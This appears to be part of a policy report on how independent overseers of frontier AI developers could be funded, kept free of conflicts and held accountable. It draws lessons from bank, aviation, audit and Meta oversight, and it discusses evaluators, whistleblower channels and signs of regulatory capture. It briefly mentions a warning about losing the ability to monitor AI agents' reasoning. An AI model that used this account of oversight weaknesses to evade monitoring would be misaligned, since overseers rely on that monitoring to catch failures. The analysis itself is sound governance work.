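In this example, an appeal overturns 35 wrongful stops but lets two additional dangerous decisions through, so it helps only if *D* is less than 17.5*W*, or about 13*W* once the delay is counted. An appeal therefore suits the release of an ordinary product better than a decision that could kill many people. For the most dangerous decisions, the appeal panel could be required to vote unanimously to lift a stop.

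Nobody can precisely measure the losses from wrongful stops and dangerous decisions, and they fall on different people. The developer bears most of the loss from a wrongful stop, although customers also lose something if a useful model arrives late. The public bears much of the loss from a dangerous decision. Management may therefore honestly conclude that a veto isn't worthwhile when the public would conclude that it is. Narrow stops reduce this disagreement because they cause smaller losses.

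### Powers that regulators did not use

The example depends on the overseer acting when it finds danger. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, found many dangers at Credit Suisse but held back its strongest powers. It later reported that it had carried out 108 on-site inspections from 2018 to 2022 and identified 382 points that needed correction, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It also opened formal proceedings against the bank several times.

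Depositors withdrew huge sums from Credit Suisse, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged a weekend takeover by its rival UBS. In a report that December, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks. Its most drastic measures, such as withdrawing the bank's licence, could have caused the panic it was trying to avoid. An AI overseer whose only real power was to shut down a developer would have the same problem. An overseer also needs smaller steps that it can use often, such as blocking one test, limiting a model to certain staff or delaying one release by two weeks.

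### Checks handed back to the manufacturer

A regulator can also weaken its own veto by relying on the company's checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, they did much of the safety assessment of software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who had to judge it did not know how much it had changed.

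Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

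Some delegation is unavoidable, because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. In 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. AI overseers will also have to rely on tests that developers run. But an overseer should repeat the most important tests itself, and its approval should lapse if the developer later changes the model significantly.

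### The objection that a veto helps rivals

A veto that binds one developer may let its competitors overtake it without making anyone safer. Developers already differ in when they pause. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some work on its models days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this could put the two companies' releases on different timetables just as both prepared to go public.

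OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after that report, so a short pause did not keep it out of the market. But OpenAI chose to pause and decided when to resume, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if an outsider stopped a company for six months.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that stops on training and release take effect only when a set number of developers have signed, as some treaties do. No company would then have to be the first to stop. But any developer whose signature is essential can delay the arrangement for all the others. A smaller group could start if its members had a large enough lead over everyone else.

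Developers may also have a common interest in checking one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine members when rumours spread, and expel those that failed. A collapse at one bank could start a run on the rest. Similarly, a disaster at one AI company could bring harsh laws for all of them, although a developer that thought it was about to win the race might accept that risk.

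Governments could make every developer wait for the same period. The Trump administration's voluntary review can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI took part with Astra. If the review were compulsory, no American company would fall behind another by waiting, but foreign competitors could still gain.

A contract should also specify whether a rival's actions are a valid reason to lift a stop. If they are, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. If they never count, an overseer might keep blocking a model long after the same abilities are available elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would let the appeal panel consider models the public can already use, but not a company's prediction of what its rivals are about to do.

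The competitive objection is weakest for decisions about safety research, appointments and budgets. A developer that refuses, for competitive reasons, to let an overseer veto releases could still let the overseer require it to repair a test environment or finish a study of deception.

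## Keeping the overseer independent, legitimate and accountable

An overseer that can delay a company's release needs funding that the company cannot cut. It also needs staff with no stake in the result, a convincing claim to its power, and someone who can correct it when it is wrong.

### Who pays the overseer

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Quick to arrange, and the company bears the cost | A strict overseer may lose its client |
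| Donations | No client to please | Donors may hold shares in developers, or stop giving |
| A levy on all developers | No single company controls the payment | Somebody must set the rate and choose who receives the money |
| Public funds | An elected legislature controls them | A government may cut them, or want a national company to succeed |

#### Fees and donations

Apollo Research usually charges a market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the organisation refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

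Accountants reduce this danger by limiting how much a firm depends on any one client. Under their international code of ethics, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client must take precautions, and in most cases must give up the audit after five such years. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers could hardly stay below 15%, since even with six clients paying equal fees, it would get almost 17% of its income from each.

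METR relies on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years, but METR can clearly afford to refuse fees.

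METR uses large amounts of free computing from the developers it studies. If a developer stopped providing it, METR's work would become slower or more expensive. The access agreement should therefore fix the amount for the whole assessment before work begins, and the final report should state what the computing was worth.

#### The levy after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

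Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. Listed companies above a certain size must pay for the board through a fee based on their market value, and they cannot withhold it because they dislike an inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's budget. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

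This levy pays for the regulator, not the audits. Each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice.

Koivula and Tlaie want to go further for AI by having developers pay into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. In July 2025 they estimated that each large company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million if the rate were 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. But they propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money, which could give developers considerable influence over the fund's first rules.

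The best evidence for pooled payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment on 473 factories there, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to about half the factories, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the effect came from pooled payment. Smokestack readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about whether a model would deceive its makers.

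A levy can still leave the industry with influence. A reader's response to *Pathways to independence*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, puts industry fees at 65% of the funding for the US Food and Drug Administration's work on human drugs and about 90% of the European Medicines Agency's budget. These figures are some years old. The American fees do not depend on whether the agency approves a drug, but Congress must renew them every five years, and before each renewal the companies negotiate with the agency over how fast it will review their products. A levy for AI oversight should have no expiry date, so that developers have no regular opportunity to bargain.

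Anthropic also thinks that funding for oversight should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to CNBC. Until then, the companies decide who reviews them and who gets paid. Reuters reports that experts see letting companies choose their reviewers as a threat to independence. Even an evaluator with its own funding, such as METR, needs an invitation from the company it evaluates.

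### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and gave the importance and urgency of the work as its reason. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies had already announced a commercial partnership in December 2025, which includes a joint business group. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, including Anthropic's Claude models, so a damaging report on Claude could cost it sales as well as evaluation fees.

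Anthropic announced the evaluation on 18 September 2026. On the same day, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 initial signatories. It asks that an evaluator, at a minimum:

- is not owned or governed by a frontier AI company
- has no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates
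- accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The signatories also want developers to admit several organisations with different viewpoints, and to let them speak to the board without management filtering what they say. Evaluators should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding should continue after an unflattering report.

The letter does not define "significant", but a joint business group looks like the kind of relationship it rules out. However, Accenture is a very large firm that could survive losing Anthropic as a client. The agreement is also non-exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators. But size did not protect Andersen's judgement. Although Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, the partners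 who managed the account had far more to lose than the firm did.

Besides ruling out equity, Anthropic wants evaluators not to depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. A big consultancy can meet this standard more easily than a small non-profit that charges fees, even if the consultancy also sells the developer's products. A better test would count all the income an evaluator gets from a developer and its products. Accenture could publish that total and avoid tying its evaluation team's pay to sales of Claude. Anthropic could ask an evaluator with no business ties to repeat a sample of the tests.

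Several of the letter's signatories also have an interest in these conditions. They signed in a personal capacity but run evaluation organisations, and a ban on other business would exclude large consultancies that compete with them for this work. The conditions are still sensible, since auditors already follow similar ones.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

Money can also connect an evaluator to a developer indirectly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, the charities support the evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations discussed in the paper, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman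 asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

METR has attracted the most criticism. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for financial auditors.

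These links do not show that anyone changed a finding, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is evidence that it can criticize a developer. Bias could also go in either direction, since a donor with shares in a developer may prefer reassuring results, while one who fears a catastrophe may prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman's point about trust still holds, because people who have to rely on a report cannot see its writer's motives.

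#### What disclosure can do

Disclosure, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, is less effective than it appears. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) summarises work by the psychologist Sunita Sah. She found that readers who learn of a conflict trust the author less but may still follow the advice to avoid signalling distrust. Disclosure can also relieve the author of guilt. It works best when people give up a conflict so that they have nothing to disclose.

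METR's conflict policy asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning every detail of its staff's conflicts. This is a good question, but METR's own staff answer it. A small panel from outside the field could answer it instead, using a private register of interests. The panel could apply rules such as these:

| Tie to the developer | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
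| Shares or options | Sell them first, or do not work on that developer |
| A recent job there | No work on that developer for two years, and never on one's own former projects |
| An approach about a future job | Report it the same day and leave the assessment if interested |
| A job there after an assessment | Wait one year |
| A partner, housemate or close relative on its staff | No work on that developer |
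| Friends, former colleagues or a shared office | Disclose the tie, and have someone without it check the main conclusions |
| A donor with a large stake | Publish the donor's name, and keep the donor away from staff who write findings |

Shares need the strictest rule because an evaluator can easily calculate the loss from a critical report. An evaluator with $2 million of a developer's stock would lose $100,000 if the report cut the share price by 5%. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. These people would have to evaluate other developers until they could sell.

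The one-year wait comes from American auditing, where a member of an audit team must normally wait that long before taking a senior finance post at the audited company. People who leave an overseer can also take its secrets with them. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the audit oversight board, who brought a confidential list of the audits the board planned to inspect. Other insiders later passed on more lists, and KPMG used them to improve its files. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the case. An AI evaluator who knew which tests were coming would be just as useful to a developer.

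The field is so small that few people with the right skills would remain if every friendship disqualified someone, which is why the table treats friends and partners differently. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The overseer should pay departing staff part of their salary during the waiting year, since otherwise only people with savings could afford to take the job.

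### Staff and the people who watch them

A developer can agree to admit evaluators without asking its employees, but the evaluators will read those employees' messages and rely on the employees to explain what happened. Staff who regard an overseer as a spy will tell it little. Staff can also defeat a board with full legal authority, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

Many employees want outside checks. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, says that more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for slower development. Jasmine Wang, who signed it, guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff at frontier developers, which is a lot for such a letter but still a minority.

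German employers need the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. AI developers could adopt a weaker version, in which elected staff representatives see the access agreement in advance and can object to particular terms. Staff should not have a veto over oversight itself, because many own shares and would lose money if a release were late.

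#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was his communication with METR, and that it gave no details and did not put the reason in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor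 what its agents think. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get IT to remove it.

OpenAI rejects the claim that it punished the three researchers for speaking out. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's statement that a thorough investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

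OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. It may have legal and privacy reasons for that, as Mowshowitz accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, although he is very critical of the company. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November, though for a narrower assessment than METR wanted.

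The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

#### What a protected channel needs

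Existing law would not settle a case like Korbak's. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act on it. Evaluators who work under a contract are not on that list. The contract would have to fill the gap with terms such as these:

- The company names the evaluators as people to whom staff may disclose information, and amends confidentiality agreements to match.
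- A written list sets out what staff may not share, such as customer data and passwords. They may share anything else that bears on the evaluation.
- Staff can reach evaluators through a system that the company does not operate, and managers may not search for who used it.
- If the company wants to dismiss someone who has dealt with evaluators in the past year, it must give written reasons to an outside adjudicator.
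- The company has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The adjudicator decides within 14 days, and meanwhile the company can suspend the person on full pay.

Someone who really had leaked secrets might contact an evaluator to gain protection. The adjudicator could deal with this quickly by reviewing the evidence privately. This procedure would have helped OpenAI in October if its account was accurate, because a neutral person could have confirmed it without publishing anyone's personnel file.

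### By what right an unelected body decides

An overseer that blocks a model's release takes something away from customers, employees and shareholders who did not choose the overseer. Business Standard reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, considers the organisation accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". He is describing whom METR wants to serve, but the public has no way to question or dismiss it. This matters little now, because METR can only investigate and publish, but it would matter a great deal if METR could block a release.

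Philosophers and social scientists have given at least four answers to the question of what makes such power legitimate.

**Expertise.** Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better, by their own reasons, when they follow it than when they follow their own judgement. By that standard, an overseer that recognised dangers more reliably than management would have a strong claim to authority. David Estlund replied in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not by itself entitle someone to be in charge. His reply is especially strong here because informed people disagree about the danger itself. Bak-Coleman dismisses the prediction that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank claim, while many evaluators entered the field because they take it seriously.

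The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). They were more willing to accept an authority when they thought it listened, stayed neutral and treated them with respect, even if they did not get the result they wanted. An overseer can apply this by hearing the developer's case before deciding. But Tyler measured whether people accept decisions, and people can accept a bad decision if the procedure seems fair.

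**Representation.** Democratic theorists such as Robert Dahl hold that people affected by decisions should have a say in them. But a frontier model may affect almost everyone, including people in countries with no influence over its developer. An overseer could still reserve seats for members of the public chosen by lot, or for people nominated by consumer groups and unions.

The sociologist Max Weber described a form of authority that people obey because valid rules give the office its power. A statute passed by elected legislators gives an overseer this authority in the eyes of the whole public, while a contract does so only for those who signed it. A contract may therefore entitle an overseer to stop a developer, but it gives the developer's customers no reason to regard the decision as theirs.

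The political scientist Giandomenico Majone combined several of these answers in his defence of independent regulators. He thought that elected politicians could legitimately leave a narrow technical task to unelected experts who explain their decisions and answer to the courts, but that politicians should decide who gains at whose expense. For AI, this suggests that experts may judge whether a model exceeds an agreed level of risk, while elected bodies set that level. No legislature has yet set one that an overseer could apply, so an overseer under contract would partly be setting the level itself.

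### Independence at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to give outsiders binding power over a technology company. Since 2020, it has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its members include lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees pay the members and can remove them for misconduct, but not for how they decide cases. This protects members from executives who dislike their decisions, although the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust eventually.

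The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

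By the board's own count, Meta had carried out or reported progress on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations in the board's first five years. That is a respectable record, but "progress" can mean very little, and a simple count gives a minor wording change the same weight as a major reform. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily and without publishing an assessment of their effect on human rights. The board's binding power covered only individual posts, so it could not stop Meta from changing the rules for all posts.

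Meta also let outsiders study its effect on the 2020 US election. University researchers took no payment from the company and had the final say over what they published. But Meta's employees analysed the raw data, and the researchers relied on the company to tell them what data existed. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and did not consider it a model for future work.

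A later criticism of one of the studies shows why such dependence matters. The study compared Facebook's ordinary feed with a chronological one. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed the ordinary feed around the election to reduce misinformation, which could have made its usual algorithm look better than it was. An evaluator at an AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a model during a week of unusually strict monitoring. The access agreement should require the company to disclose, while a test is running, any change that could affect it.

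### Who can question, overrule and dismiss the overseer

A secure overseer can still be lazy or unreasonable. A written record of its reasons provides only what Rosenbacke and colleagues call answerability. Accountability also requires someone who can correct or punish the overseer after hearing those reasons.

| | Overseer created by contract | Overseer created by statute |
|---|---|---|
| Question it | The developer and the appeal panel receive full written reasons; the public receives a summary | The same, and a legislative committee can call it to give evidence |
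| Overrule it | The appeal panel, or a court if the overseer broke the contract | A court, if the decision was unlawful or unreasonable |
| Dismiss its members | An appointing panel on which developers have no majority, for listed reasons | The official named in the law |
| Abolish it | Nobody during the term, except for serious misconduct | The legislature |

Courts are a weaker check than they may appear in the table. American judges reviewing a public agency normally ask whether it followed the law and gave a rational explanation. They do not usually replace its technical judgement with their own. Courts are also slow, so urgent disputes need to go to the appeal panel.

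The overseer should also be reviewed regularly by outsiders. The International Monetary Fund and World Bank examine how well countries supervise their banks, and publish many of the results. Every three years, a team from another country's testing institute could similarly review a sample of the overseer's decisions, including decisions not to act. The team should not reopen old cases, but the appointing panel should have to consider its report before filling the next vacancy.

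#### Independence against accountability

Any power to correct an overseer can also be used to pressure it, as the history of the American audit board shows. The board's levy protects it from the companies, and the law originally let the SEC dismiss board members only for serious misconduct or failure to do the job. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down that protection because it left the president with too little control over the board. The SEC dismissed the board's chair in 2021, and another chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new leadership in 2025. Elected politicians now have more influence over the board, so its members have more reason to worry about the next election.

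Fixed, non-renewable terms reduce the problem, especially if they are staggered. If a body has five members with five-year terms and replaces one each year, a hostile appointing authority needs three years to obtain a majority. The people who set the overseer's budget should not also appoint its members or hear appeals. Members should be dismissed only for their conduct, never for a particular finding.

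Giving developers seats on the overseer's board could weaken its independence. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an industry-funded regulator under a public agency, with a board made up of one director from each member company and several independent directors. Staff on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules. Mark accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but replies that companies already influence policy through lobbying the public cannot see. They do, but with five companies and five independent directors, the companies would need to persuade only one independent director to win any vote on which they agreed. Developers could instead advise the technical committees without voting on the board.

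Licensing may provide some accountability sooner. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws on independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. The state could use such a register to expose evaluators that break their own conflict-of-interest rules. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

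### Telling capture from cooperation

Friendly relations between an overseer and a developer are not a sign of capture. Engineers who trust an evaluator report problems earlier, and an evaluator who corrects a factual error after a complaint has done the job properly. Friendly relations differ from capture in what happens when cooperation would go against the developer's interests.

| Cooperation | Capture |
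|---|---|
| The developer's comments correct facts | Its comments soften conclusions without new evidence |
| The overseer chooses some tests that the developer did not suggest | It tests only the claims the developer offers |
| It lets the developer choose a convenient time for routine visits and makes some unannounced ones | It never arrives unannounced |
| Serious findings have deadlines, and somebody checks the repair | The same findings reappear every year without consequences |
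| It sometimes disagrees with other evaluators, and explains why | It adopts the developer's reply to every outside critic |
| Few of its staff go on to work for the developer | A job there is the normal next step |

Changes between drafts tell an outside reviewer more than a low number of serious findings, which is weak evidence either way because the developer may be safe. Suppose an overseer's drafts contain 40 findings, and it changes the severity of 13 after hearing from the developer, lowering 12 and raising one. If increases and reductions were equally likely, at least 12 of the 13 changes would be reductions only about once in 600 cases. This would not prove capture, because a developer has good reason to point out mistakes that make it look bad and little reason to mention the others. The reviewer should therefore read the evidence for the 12 reductions. If most rest on new facts,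 the process worked. If most rest only on the developer's objections, the appointing panel should replace the people responsible.
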